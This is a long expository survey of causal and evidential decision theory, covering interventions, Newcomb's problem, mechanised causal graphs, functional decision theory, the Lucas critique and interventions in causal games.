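On these figures, leaving the system alone raises the probability of a good outcome from 0.82 to 0.9, which contradicts the first reason. A causal decision theorist doesn't have this problem. The 0.9 comes from the original distribution, and each 0.5 comes from a distribution that an intervention has changed. The original distribution is not an average of the changed ones.

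Vassend doesn't require agents to have beliefs about what they will do. The proof assumes only that their other beliefs are consistent with some set of probabilities for their options. This assumption is slightly too weak, because the two reasons are consistent if the agent is certain to leave the system alone, in which case P(good) is 0.9. The proof must therefore also assume that interference has a positive probability, which is natural for somebody who is still deciding.

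An evidential decision theorist can still give the right advice, since 0.9 is higher than 0.5. One way to get these numbers is to add the agent's act to the graph, with an arrow into X, and condition on it. Vassend replies that this requires first working out how the disturbed system differs from the undisturbed one, and that doing so is causal reasoning. If evidential decision theorists may adopt any conditional probabilities they like, they can also copy the do-probabilities in the smoking example, and the two theories no longer differ. This reply is persuasive when the agent has only a causal model to go on. But an owner with records of amateur repairs on similar computers could learn the numbers from those records, provided people's reasons for attempting repairs were unrelated to the computer's state.

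Evidential decision theorists could also give up the first reason and accept that leaving the computer alone makes it more likely to work. Vassend thinks this has a drawback. If the computer has frozen about once every three weeks, it is natural to give it a 2/3 chance of getting through the next week. On the evidential view, the owner must lower this figure if there is any chance of tampering, so they can't form an expectation about the computer without considering their own future acts. The drawback seems small, because the record comes from weeks when nobody tampered with the computer. The owner can still use 2/3 as the probability given that they leave it alone, and the overall probability should be lower if they might tamper with it.

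A further objection is that evidential decision theory is only a theory of which acts are rational and needs no account of how acts influence events. Vassend answers that people often lack the probabilities for an expected-utility calculation. The computer's owner may have no idea how likely it is to survive a repair attempt, but can still infer from the two reasons that leaving it alone is best. A theory of rational choice should be able to represent this inference. An evidential agent could reason similarly if it believed that the computer is more likely to work if left alone than if tampered with. But while the agent might still interfere, it cannot express within a single distribution that leaving the computer alone makes no difference. Vassend's argument therefore identifies a limit on the reasons that evidential decision theory can represent, but not a case in which the theory's recommendation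 is bad.

### Doing nothing as an option

Vassend also criticises interventionists who treat every decision as an intervention. An agent's options should include the empty intervention, which leaves every mechanism in place and so differs from holding X at its present value. Suppose U changes at random from day to day and X matches it on 90% of days. An agent who fixes X at today's value still has a 0.9 chance of a good outcome today, but only a 0.5 chance tomorrow, because X no longer responds to U.

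Lee and Bareinboim include the empty intervention, which leaves the system alone, among the options in a bandit problem and use the graph to determine when it could be the best one. It can be strictly better than the other options only when a hidden factor influences both the outcome and something upstream of it, because otherwise some setting of the outcome's direct causes is always at least as good. In Vassend's example, an agent that could observe U would set X to match it and succeed every time, but an agent that can't has to rely on the existing mechanism to match X to U.

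An agent that intervenes on too many variables may therefore never find the best policy. In a simulation by Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, an agent that always set both of two variables never found it, and its average regret was 3,198. An agent that used the graph to rule out inferior kinds of intervention in advance had an average regret of 50.

When X is the agent's own choice, the empty intervention means following one's inclination, which is the worst of the three policies in the casino. The best policy is to go against one's inclination. This is a soft intervention because the gambler's act still depends on drink and lights, but in the opposite way.

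## Choices that are predicted or copied

Gamblers in the casino won more often by going against their inclination, because the machines' odds depended on drink and lights, not on whether a gambler followed an inclination. If the casino could also recognise the gamblers who had learned to switch, it could set the odds against them too, and they would lose their 45% win rate. The odds would then depend on the rule that takes a gambler from an inclination to a machine. A graph with a single node for the choice can't represent this, because the rule is the mechanism of that node and not a separate variable.

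### A node for the decision rule

A mechanised graph gives each variable one new parent, whose value is the variable's mechanism. For a decision, this mechanism is the agent's decision rule. In the version that *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) defines, the new parent of every other variable holds the parameters of that variable's probability table.

If no arrows connect the new nodes to one another, changing one of them is a soft intervention, and by modularity the other mechanisms stay the same. An arrow from one new node to another means that changing the first mechanism changes the second. In games, such arrows often point to a decision rule, because players choose their rules in light of each other's. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from a decision rule to the predictor's forecasting mechanism.

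MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, use this arrow in place of the "predisposition" in the usual graph. The agent observes nothing relevant before it chooses, so its rule R is simply "take one box" or "take both", if we leave out random choices. Folding the predictor's mechanism into the prediction, we can write the probability of a rule r, a decision d and a full box as

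$$P(r, d, \text{full}) = P(r)\, P(d \mid r)\, P(\text{full} \mid r)$$

The intervention do(D = d) removes the factor for the decision, and do(R = r) removes the factor for the rule. Summing over the variables that remain gives

$$P(\text{full} \mid do(D = d)) = \sum_r P(r)\, P(\text{full} \mid r)$$

$$P(\text{full} \mid do(R = r)) = P(\text{full} \mid r)$$

The sum doesn't contain d, so setting the decision has no effect on the box, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, as before. Setting the rule does affect the box. With the 99% accurate predictor, the one-box rule is worth $979,000 more than the two-box rule, the same margin as when conditioning on the choice. Both results come from the same operator and the same graph, so the remaining dispute is over which node an agent should imagine setting.

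The arrow from the rule to the prediction is a stronger assumption than accuracy. Sjölander gives Newcomb's problem a graph in which two things can influence the prediction: the decision theory that the agent follows, and other traits such as age, sex and education. Suppose that a policy-maker could switch people from evidential to causal decision theory, and let Δ be the resulting rise in the probability that the predictor forecasts two boxes. If agents have accurate models of their situation, the causal theory earns more on average whenever

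$$\Delta < \frac{\text{small sum}}{\text{large sum}} = \frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.001$$

A predictor that uses only age and education might be very accurate, because these traits may strongly influence how people decide. But its prediction would stay the same if a course in decision theory changed somebody's rule. Δ would then be 0, and people who learned from the course to take both boxes would be $1,000 better off. If the predictor instead uses eye movements or neural activity that differ between followers of the two theories, Δ could be close to 1. A record of successful predictions isn't enough to tell these two cases apart.

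### When the agent can see the money

In a variant of the problem, both boxes are transparent. The predictor has put the million in the second box if and only if it expected the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full. There is now also an arrow from the prediction to the decision, because the agent sees the result of the prediction before choosing. A decision rule has to give a response to a full box and a response to an empty one, so there are four rules that don't involve chance. If the predictor is right 99% of the time about the response to a full box, their expected winnings are:

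| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Chance that it is full | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | 0.99 | $990,000 |
| Take one | Take both | 0.99 | $990,010 |
| Take both | Take one | 0.01 | $10,010 |
| Take both | Take both | 0.01 | $11,000 |

An agent that sees a full box and takes its contents as given compares $1,000,000 for taking that box alone with $1,001,000 for taking both. Evidential and causal decision theory therefore recommend taking both boxes. Because the evidential agent can already see the contents, its decision is no longer evidence about them. However, agents of either kind will rarely see a full box, since the predictor expects them to take both, and they average $11,000.

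MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent must make two changes to the causal calculation to get $990,010. It must intervene on its rule instead of its decision, and it must stop conditioning on what it sees. If it chose among rules but still took the full box as given, it would again compare $1,000,000 with $1,001,000. A decision theory that makes both changes is "updateless", meaning that it picks the rule that looked best before the observation and then follows it.

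Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue for updateless choice with a case of blackmail. A researcher who has an artificial agent's source code, and can predict its behaviour perfectly, has written a virus that will cost the agent $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The virus would also hurt the researcher, who will therefore release it only if the agent is sure to pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper than refusing, so an agent that conditions on the release pays. An agent whose rule is to refuse would lose $150 million if the virus were released, but the researcher has no reason to release it against such an agent.

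### Predicting the act or predicting the rule

In some versions of the transparent problem, the predictor forecasts the act itself and fills the box if and only if the agent will take one box. The prediction and the decision then depend on each other, which creates a cycle.

Suppose an agent takes both boxes when the second is full and only the second when it is empty. If the second box is full, the agent takes both, so a correct predictor would have left it empty. If it is empty, the agent takes only that box, so a correct predictor would have filled it. The equations have no solution, because they are the same as the earlier pair in which X copies Y and Y is the opposite of X. If the agent instead takes one box when the second is full and both when it is empty, the equations have two solutions. Neal observes that the predictor is right about this second agent whatever it predicts, and concludes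 that such scenarios are not entirely coherent.

Treating the arrows as correlations doesn't remove the difficulty. Even if the problem specifies only that the box is full in 99% of the cases where agents take one box and empty in 99% of the cases where they take both, a population of contrary agents makes this false. Excluding contrary agents would restrict the choices that the theory is supposed to evaluate.

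MacDermott and colleagues avoid a cycle by letting the prediction depend on the agent's decision rule. The predictor forecasts how the agent would respond to a full box, which the rule determines regardless of what the agent later sees. The rule influences the prediction, and the rule and the prediction together determine the decision. The predictor foresees that the contrary agent would take both boxes if the second were full, so it leaves the second box empty. The agent then takes only the empty box and gets nothing. The forecast was still correct, because it concerned what the agent would have done with a full box.

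### A prisoner's dilemma against the same program

An agent that chooses a rule does not always affect everything that matches its choice. For example, two agents run identical source code, and each must cooperate or defect without communicating. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

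When an agent plays against an identical program and intervenes on its own decision, it holds the other program's probability of cooperating fixed at some p. It expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, so it defects, and so does its twin. Each gets 1, although both would have got 2 by cooperating. The agent's calculation averages over outcomes in which one twin cooperates and the other defects, which can't happen because the programs are identical.

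MacDermott and colleagues show that intervening on an agent's decision rule need not affect its twin. In their physical graph, the source code is a common cause of the two agents' rules, with no arrow between them. Setting one agent's rule cuts that rule off from the source code but doesn't change the twin's rule. The intervention affects the twin only in what they call a logical-causal model, which has an arrow from the agent's rule to the twin's to represent a logical connection.

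The two distinctions, between acts and rules and between physical and logical causation, can be combined with the evidential approach to give six decision theories:

| Theory | How it evaluates an option | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Identical program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Conditions on the decision and the observation | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Causal | Intervenes physically on the decision, conditions on the observation | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
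| Updateful functional | Intervenes logically on the decision, conditions on the observation | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | Conditions on the decision rule | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless causal | Intervenes physically on the decision rule | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional | Intervenes logically on the decision rule | One box | One box | Cooperate |

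The recommendation for transparent boxes concerns an agent that sees the million. MacDermott and colleagues think the updateful functional theory is new. It requires reversing the graph's arrow from the rule to the decision, so that choosing an act logically affects the rule.

Updateless evidential theory agrees with functional theory in all three problems and requires no logical graph, only the probabilities that connect rules with outcomes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it is probably an adequate substitute. The theories seem to differ only on problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking problem. In that problem, a gene causes both smoking and cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. Functional theory recommends smoking, because the gene doesn't depend on the output of anyone's decision procedure. An evidential theory has to explain why choosing to smoke,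 or having a rule that leads to smoking, isn't evidence of having the gene.

### Changing one copy or changing what the program outputs

A causal model has to specify what it means to intervene on each of its variables. For the twins, three different changes could count as "making the program cooperate". Somebody could alter the compiled program on one machine, which would change only that copy. Somebody could rewrite the source code before it is copied, which would change both copies. These two changes are physical interventions, and causal decision theory correctly recommends making a single copy defect and making the common source code cooperate.

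A logical intervention differs from both because it supposes that this very program, with its code unchanged, outputs "cooperate" on this input, and so cooperates wherever it runs. *Functional Decision Theory* compares the agent in Newcomb's problem and the predictor's model of that agent to two calculators working out 6288 + 1048, and the comparison also fits the twins. If one calculator displays 7336, the other will too, provided it works, even on the other side of the world, though neither causes the other's result. But if both calculators happen to be pink, buying a green one in place of the first would not change the colour of the second.

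With F(x) for the output of the agent's decision function on input x, the theory recommends the act a with the highest value of

$$E[V \mid do(F(x) = a)]$$

where V is the utility of the outcome. This looks like causal decision theory with a different node. An observation, however, doesn't lead the agent to condition on anything. It changes x, and with it the node on which the agent intervenes. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange from the research institute where Soares and Fallenstein worked, describes the aim as choosing the output with the best effects "across all instances of that algorithm".

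Functional theory can also give a stable answer where causal theory doesn't. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) discusses a case in which Death's book lists the city where the agent will die tomorrow, based on a reliable prediction of where the agent will be. If the agent is fairly sure that it will stay in Damascus, the book probably lists Damascus, and do(flee) looks safer. But once it is fairly sure that it will flee to Aleppo, do(stay) looks safer. Under functional theory, the agent intervenes on the output of its decision function, which also changes the entry in the book. It therefore expects to die in either city and may as well stay to avoid a tiring journey.

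The difficulty is that a program has only one output for a given input. If it defects, "this program cooperates" is mathematically false, like "6288 + 1048 = 7337". Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible antecedent a counterpossible. *Functional Decision Theory* considers avoiding these conditionals by having the agent imagine that it used a different function. But this doesn't help unless the agent also imagines that everyone who predicts its actual function predicts the new one instead, and working out who would do so raises the original question again.

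Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, thinks the difficulty is less general. Most people don't know which function describes their decision-making. When they ask what would happen if their algorithm recommended one box, "their algorithm" can mean whichever algorithm they would have in that case. They could have had a different algorithm, so the supposition is not impossible, and functional decision theory still recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem on this reading. An artificial agent that can read its own source code may be unable to use this reading. For such agents, Kocurek argues that existing accounts of counterpossibles could make the calculation coherent, though which account is best remains an open question. Kocurek defends only the coherence of the functional calculation, not its advice, and favours causal decision theory.

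### Whether an action is a single node

Soares and Fallenstein also object to the way causal decision theory describes the agent. The theory needs a graph with one node for the agent's action, and it cuts that node off from its causes whenever the agent evaluates an option. But in an accurate description of a computer, many transistors produce an action together, and no single node stands for it. One may be able to draw a boundary around those transistors, but this gets harder if the agent spreads itself over several machines. Some actions might also take so much computation that the agent overheats, and a graph that leaves out the transistors may be unable to represent this side effect of choosing.

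Part of this complaint applies to all causal graphs. Epidemiologists use "smoking" as a variable, though it isn't a basic physical entity either. The complaint is stronger when the details left out of the node also connect it to something else that matters, such as another copy of the program. The single node then doesn't show this dependence explicitly, and cutting its incoming arrows removes the only sign of it from the graph.

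Replacing the action with an algorithm makes the graph harder to draw. As Soares and Fallenstein admit, it requires finding every place where the algorithm runs, even if it is written in a different language or disguised. Partial copies are even harder to handle. Suppose that the opponent in the prisoner's dilemma does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The agent should expect 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 from cooperating and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 from defecting, so it should cooperate. This calculation is easy once the 80% is given, but there is no general method for working out from two programs how strongly the output of one logically depends on the output of the other.

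### What trials can measure

Causal decision theory requires knowing the effects of one's possible acts. MacDermott and colleagues suggest learning these through a randomized trial, in which one finds sufficiently similar agents who face the same problem, assigns each an act at random, and records what they get. In a problem with a predictor, the trial estimates the effect of do(decision) only if the predictor could not have foreseen the assignments.

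Suppose that half the participants in a trial are disposed to take one box. The predictor examines them and fills the boxes before the experimenter flips a coin to determine what each participant must do. Those assigned to take one box average $500,000, and those assigned to take both average $501,000. If the experimenter instead flips the coins in advance, and the predictor learns the assignments with 99% accuracy, the averages are $990,000 and $11,000. The assignments are equally random in both trials, but in the second they affect the winnings through the prediction as well as through the act. The second trial therefore doesn't test do(decision), which requires that Pearl's extra node F have an arrow only to the decision, because F would also need an arrow to the prediction.

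Updateless causal theory needs a different trial, in which the experimenter randomly assigns decision rules. The predictor must be able to examine participants after they get their rules, because the trial is partly meant to measure how the rule influences the prediction. Evidential theory needs no assignments, only records of what similar agents observed, did and received.

No trial can randomise the output of a fixed program on a fixed input. An experimenter could give the twins different programs, but this would measure the effect of having a different program. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how agents that follow functional decision theory could learn what they need to know. *Functional Decision Theory* concedes that this is perhaps the theory's largest open problem, and takes the graph of logical dependencies as given. It argues in defence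 that people seem able to reason about who is predicting them without a formal method.

Soares and Fallenstein describe an algorithm that attempts to do without the graph. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, and for each policy looks for a mathematical proof that if the agent's program outputs this policy, the outcome follows. It recommends the first policy for which it finds a proof. In the blackmail case, it can prove that a program that refuses never meets the virus, so it recommends refusing. But suppose it has to advise a program that always outputs "low", where "high" would lead to the best outcome, "medium" to the next best and "low" to the worst. The algorithm can prove that the program doesn't output "medium". In ordinary logic a false statement implies anything, so it can also prove that if the program outputs "medium", the best outcome follows. It may then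 recommend "medium" even though "high" is better. The algorithm avoids this mistake when evaluating its own output, but Soares and Fallenstein doubt that this sort of implication captures what "would happen".

*Operationalizing FDT*, a forum post, tries to define a logical version of the do-operator. Its main example is a traveller dying in the desert, whom a driver will rescue only if the driver predicts that the traveller will pay after reaching town. Once in town, a traveller who considers only the effects of paying has no reason to pay. In the logical graph, being in town is downstream of whether the traveller's algorithm pays, so the traveller has already observed an effect of the variable being set. The operator must therefore cut the incoming arrows and also discard what the traveller knows about downstream variables, or the calculation will treat the rescue as settled. Ordinary decisions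 usually don't require this second step, because the effects of an act lie in the future.

The post suggests finding logical arrows as one does with ordinary variables, by checking which mathematical facts are independent given others. But an agent that already knows the facts assigns them probabilities of 0 or 1, which reveal no dependence. The agent would have to return to a state in which it didn't know them, or measure how much their shortest proofs have in common. Even then, the procedure starts from "an intuitive guess" about the graph, which the checks can only correct.

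### The reply that the box is already filled

Causal decision theorists can accept nearly everything in the mechanised graph, including that the agent's rule influenced the prediction and that a one-box rule was the better one to have during the examination. But if we split the rule into two nodes, the rule during the examination and the rule now, only the earlier one physically affects the box. Changing the rule now would affect the box no more than changing the act would. Somebody who evaluates do(decision rule) while standing in front of the boxes is therefore working out which rule would have been best to have earlier, which they can no longer change.

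On this view the predictor rewards a disposition, and the act of leaving $1,000 behind earns nothing. *Functional Decision Theory* attributes to the philosopher James Joyce the related argument that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, so the wealth of one-boxers doesn't count in favour of their choice. The paper answers that one can invent a problem to reward any bad theory. If a predictor paid only people who always pick the alphabetically first option, nobody would infer that this is a good way to choose. But Newcomb's predictor pays anyone it expects to take one box, for whatever reason. This shows that the problem isn't biased against a particular method of reasoning. It doesn't answer the point about timing, because expecting an act is still different from responding to it.

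The point about timing is clearest when the boxes are transparent. Schwarz holds that taking both is rational there because it guarantees $1,000 more, even though almost everyone who irrationally takes one box leaves with a million. A harsher version appears in the forum post *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*. The agent sees a live bomb in the left-hand box and can avoid it by taking the right-hand box for a small fee. The predictor put the bomb there because it expected the agent to take the right-hand box, and it errs once in a trillion trillion cases. Functional theory recommends taking the left-hand box. Agents who follow that rule almost never see a bomb and save the fee, so they do better on average. But this agent does see a bomb, so following the rule will kill it, and it can no longer benefit from the better average.

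The functional theorist's best evidence against the causal theory is that an agent following it would sometimes bind itself in advance to act against it. Before the predictor examines it, a causal agent would sign a binding contract to take one box, because signing would influence the prediction. It would refuse a contract not to smoke, because signing wouldn't change its genes. Soares and Fallenstein find the same pattern with the twins. A causal agent that can rewrite itself before it is copied will make itself cooperate, but one that can do so only afterwards will remain a defector. Its goals are the same at both times, and only what its choice can causally affect has changed. Some causal decision theorists accept this as rational. They see no inconsistency in valuing a change to the agent's decision rule differently on Monday, when it would influence the predictor, and on Tuesday, when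 it wouldn't.

Neal argues that the causal theory gives the right advice in every version of Newcomb's problem, once we specify how the predictor works. A realistic predictor might sort people into categories, such as philosophy students with high blood pressure, and predict that each person will do what most people in their category have done. The agent's deliberation can't influence what those people did, so Neal recommends taking both boxes. Unless the other people in the category reason much as the agent does, functional theory might have to agree, since such a predictor is more like a gene than a model of the agent's reasoning.

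Near-perfect accuracy, on the other hand, would in Neal's view require the predictor to simulate the agent's thoughts in detail. If the simulation is conscious, an agent looking at the boxes can't tell whether it is the original or the simulation. Suppose it gives probability q to being the simulation and wants the original to get as much money as possible. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If it is the original, taking one box costs $1,000. The expected advantage of one box is therefore

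$$1{,}000{,}000\,q - 1{,}000\,(1 - q)$$

which is positive if q is above about 0.001. Here do(decision) can itself reach the box, and the causal agent takes one box without intervening on its rule or on anything logical.

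## Other agents who respond to the intervention

Newcomb's predictor makes one forecast and then does nothing, but most people affected by an intervention can respond when they hear about it. An ordinary calculation with do(X = x) does not allow for this, because it leaves every mechanism except that of X unchanged. If some of those mechanisms are people's decision rules, the calculation assumes that these people will go on choosing by the same rules.

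### Lucas's critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made this objection to the models that governments used to forecast the effects of their policies. The models contained equations for things like household spending, with coefficients estimated from past data. Lucas pointed out that such equations summarise people's decision rules, which depend on what people expect the government to do. A new policy changes those expectations, so the old coefficients may no longer hold. Ragnar Frisch had presented this argument in 1938.

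Suppose a government has occasionally sent every household an unexpected $1,000. The households didn't count on another payment, so they spent $100 and saved the rest. An economist could correctly estimate that do(payment = $1,000) raises spending by $100. But if the government promises $1,000 every year, households can spend nearly all of it each year without running down their savings. The estimate doesn't apply to the promised payments, because it depended on a decision rule that the promise changes.

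*How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (2020) quotes Lucas describing a policy as a change in the parameters of a model or in "the function generating the values of policy variables". Such a policy is a new mechanism that people can learn about and plan around. The paper argues that Lucas went too far in claiming that nobody could ever support such policy rules with evidence.

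Economists still have to allow for the critique. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) evaluates interest rate paths by treating each one as a series of surprises, and concedes that forward-looking people would notice if the surprises formed a pattern. One defence, which it traces to Leeper and Zha (2003) and Sims and Zha (2006), is that the public is slow to notice a modest change. *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024) shows that a series of shocks and a new policy rule can produce the same path. The critique matters if people see that path as a change of regime rather than a disturbance within the existing one. The defence therefore works for small or brief interventions, but not for a policy meant to change what people expect.

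### Games on causal graphs

Predicting how people will respond requires a model of how they choose their decision rules. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) builds one by combining causal graphs with game theory. A causal game is a causal graph in which some nodes are decisions and others are utilities, each belonging to an agent. Arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it chooses. The decisions have no mechanisms until the agents pick their rules. Whatever rules they pick, the result must be an ordinary causal model, in which the do-operator works as usual.

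The model also needs an assumption about how agents pick their rules. For each decision, a "rationality relation" lists the rules that the agent might adopt, given all the other mechanisms, including other agents' rules. A common assumption is that each agent picks a best response, a rule that maximises its expected utility given those mechanisms. If every agent makes one decision and all the rules are best responses to one another, they form a Nash equilibrium. Two agents' rules can depend on each other, so the arrows between mechanisms in the mechanised graph can form a loop even though the graph of ordinary variables has none.

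Hammond and colleagues distinguish interventions by whether the agents can adapt to them. A post-policy intervention changes an ordinary variable after the agents have settled on their rules, so none of them adapts. A pre-policy intervention changes a mechanism, and the agents know about it when they choose their rules, so they play a slightly different game. The two kinds differ in what the agents know, not in the order of moves within the game. "Hidden" and "announced" are simpler names for them.

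### A firm that hires graduates

*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* adapts Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market as its main example. A worker is either hard-working or lazy and decides whether to go to university. A firm sees whether the worker has a degree, but not whether they are hard-working, and decides whether to hire them. Getting the job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, while going to university lowers it by 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. University teaches nothing in this model. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker, and gets 0 by rejecting a lazy one.

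If a share h of some group of applicants is hard-working, the firm's average payoff from hiring them is 3h − 2(1 − h) = 5h − 2, and its average payoff from rejecting them is −h. Hiring is better when

$$5h - 2 > -h, \quad \text{that is, when } h > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

Suppose that half of all workers are hard-working. In one equilibrium, everybody goes to university and the firm hires only graduates. Hard workers get 5 − 1 = 4 and lazy ones get 5 − 2 = 3, and either would get 0 without a degree. The firm does well to hire graduates because half of them are hard-working. Rejecting non-graduates doesn't lower its payoff, because there aren't any. The rule is also reasonable if the firm expects that at most a third of any people who skipped university would be hard-working. This belief is plausible because lazy workers save more by skipping it.

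Now suppose somebody prevents all the workers from going to university. The effect on the workers depends on whether the firm knows about this. If it doesn't, it treats the missing degrees as a sign of laziness and hires nobody. The workers' average payoff falls from 3.5 to 0, and the firm's falls from 0.5 to −0.5. If the firm does know, it hires all the workers, because half of these non-graduates are hard-working, which is more than a third. The workers then get 5 each, an average gain of 1.5, and the firm gets 0.5 again.

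In the hidden case, the firm never finds out about the intervention, so an ordinary do-calculation is correct. In the announced case, the intervention is on the workers' decision rule, and the firm then chooses a new best response. Hammond and colleagues point out that earlier work treated a soft intervention on a variable as equivalent to setting its mechanism node. The two are essentially equivalent when there is only one agent and it remembers enough of what it has seen and done, but with several agents they can have opposite effects. They do here because the firm's rule depends on the workers' rule.

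An announced intervention can also remove a signal. Suppose a lottery sends a random half of the workers to university, and the firm knows this. The firm can then learn nothing about a worker from a degree, so it hires everybody, and the workers get 5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 4.25 on average. The intervention has this definite result even though the original game has no equilibrium in which workers go to university at random like this, so nobody could find the result by conditioning on the rule.

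### Why a query can have several answers

The equilibrium in which everybody goes to university is one of several. Hammond and colleagues describe three kinds of equilibrium for the case where half the workers are hard-working. The table gives the workers' average payoff in each.

| Equilibrium | No intervention | Hidden do(no university) | Hidden do(university) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody goes, and the firm hires non-graduates | 5 | 5 | −1.5 to 3.5 |
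| Half the hard workers go, and the firm hires all graduates and 80% of non-graduates | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Everybody goes, and the firm hires all graduates and would hire at most 60% of non-graduates | 3.5 | 0 to 3 | 3.5 |

At the percentages in the second row, hard workers are indifferent about going to university, since they get 4 with a degree and 0.8 × 5 = 4 without one. Of 1,000 workers, 250 go to university and 750 don't. Hard workers make up 250 of those 750, exactly a third, so the firm is indifferent about hiring non-graduates.

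The ranges occur because an equilibrium need not fix how an agent would respond to something that never happens. When nobody has a degree, the firm may have any rule for graduates. Forcing everybody to attend then gives the workers 5q − 1.5 on average, where q is the probability that the firm hires a graduate. (Hammond and colleagues list only the two extremes, −1.5 and 3.5.)

A causal query about a game therefore generally has a set of answers, one for each equilibrium. Equations in a loop raise the same problem when they have several solutions, and knowing every payoff would not solve it. Watching the firm might show which equilibrium it is in, but if everybody goes to university, there will be no record of how it treats non-graduates. Hammond and colleagues suggest asking what holds in every equilibrium, reporting the highest and lowest answers, or assigning probabilities to the agents'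 policies.

An observation can narrow the set, but differently from an intervention. Learning that a worker chose to go to university rules out the first equilibrium, so the worker's expected payoff is either 4 in the second, where only hard workers go, or 3.5 in the third. Under do(university), the first equilibrium remains possible, and lazy workers have to attend too.

Announcing do(no university) reduces the set to the single value 5, because the firm has only one best response to a population of non-graduates. Other announced interventions leave more than one value. If both sides know that everybody has become hard-working, workers get 5 in the equilibria where nobody goes to university and 4 in those where everybody goes. But the firm hires every worker either way, so the probability of getting a job is 1 in all of them. In the second equilibrium of the original game, this probability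 was 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.85. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* gives it as 0.9, which is the figure for hard workers alone.

### Four primitive interventions

Real interventions may be known to some agents and not to others. They may also change which variables exist or what the agents can see. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* builds all of these from four operations:

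1. Replace the mechanism of an ordinary variable, as do(X = x) does.
2. Fix or change a mechanism node. This can impose a decision rule on an agent, alter a probability table, or change how an agent picks its rule.
3. Add a new variable, with its own mechanism and arrows.
4. Remove a variable.

A theorem states that these operations are sound and complete. They are sound because each turns one causal game into another, and complete because some sequence of them can produce any change from one game to another. To prove completeness, one adds all the variables of the new game, removes all those of the old one, and then attaches the new rationality relations. The first operation isn't necessary, because removing a variable and adding a replacement does the same thing. The theorem guarantees that the notation can express every intervention, but it doesn't help identify which operations make up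 a given policy.

Some interventions on ordinary variables also change what an agent has reason to respond to. If the firm can no longer see who has a degree, its best rule doesn't depend on how workers decide about university, so the arrow from the workers' rule to the firm's disappears from the mechanised graph. If half the workers are hard-working, the firm hires everybody, and nobody has a reason to go to university.

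When agents know about different interventions, an analyst can answer a query in stages. The analyst applies the changes that the first agent knows about, works out that agent's rule and holds it fixed, then adds or reverses changes until the game is as the next agent sees it, and repeats the process. A second theorem shows that such a sequence exists for any division of knowledge among the agents, though the calculation is intractable in general.

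The paper illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma. Alice and Bob get one year each if both cooperate and two each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other gets five years. Someone tells Alice, but not Bob, that both will go free if both cooperate. In the game Alice sees, mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, and so is mutual defection. If she chooses between them by tossing a coin while Bob defects as before, the expected total sentence is

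$$0.5 \times 5 + 0.5 \times 4 = 4.5 \text{ years}$$

instead of 4. The offer increases the expected sentence, whether it is genuine or a lie, because Bob never cooperates and so nobody ever collects the reward.

Alice makes this mistake because she assumes that Bob sees the same game. If she knew that he hadn't heard about the offer, she would expect him to defect and would defect too. In *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025) extend these graphs to agents who disagree about which game they are playing and about what the others believe. Their running example is an AI agent undergoing an evaluation. They prove that the classical kinds of equilibrium carry over, but they consider these often unrealistic here because the agents may not start from the same beliefs. They propose a more realistic alternative based on repeatedly working out best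 responses to best responses.

### Commitment as an announced intervention

An agent can also intervene on its own rule and tell the others. In another game from *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, a leader chooses top or bottom and a follower chooses left or right. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

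The leader gets 1 more from top than from bottom, whatever the follower does. The only equilibrium is therefore top and left, which gives the leader 2. If the leader publicly commits to bottom, the follower switches to right and the leader gets 3. If the leader commits to bottom in secret, the follower still chooses left and the leader gets 1. (The paper gives 2, but that doesn't match its payoffs.) The best commitment is to choose top with probability 2/3. The follower is then indifferent between left and right, and if it chooses right, the leader gets 2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 3 ≈ 3.67.

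If the follower's behaviour is held fixed, whatever it is, committing to bottom lowers the leader's payoff by 1, so the whole benefit of committing comes from the follower's response. Similarly, a contract to take one box in Newcomb's problem benefits the signer only through the predictor's response.

Deterrence also depends on a response. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025), a review of work combining causality and game theory, models deterrence by turning an adversary's attack into a decision with its own utility. The adversary can then adjust its strategy when an intervention is announced. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses announced interventions to guide a group of learning agents towards a desired outcome. In *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025) build a game from a structural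 causal model, in which every move is an intervention on a variable that some agent controls.

### Finding the agents by experiment

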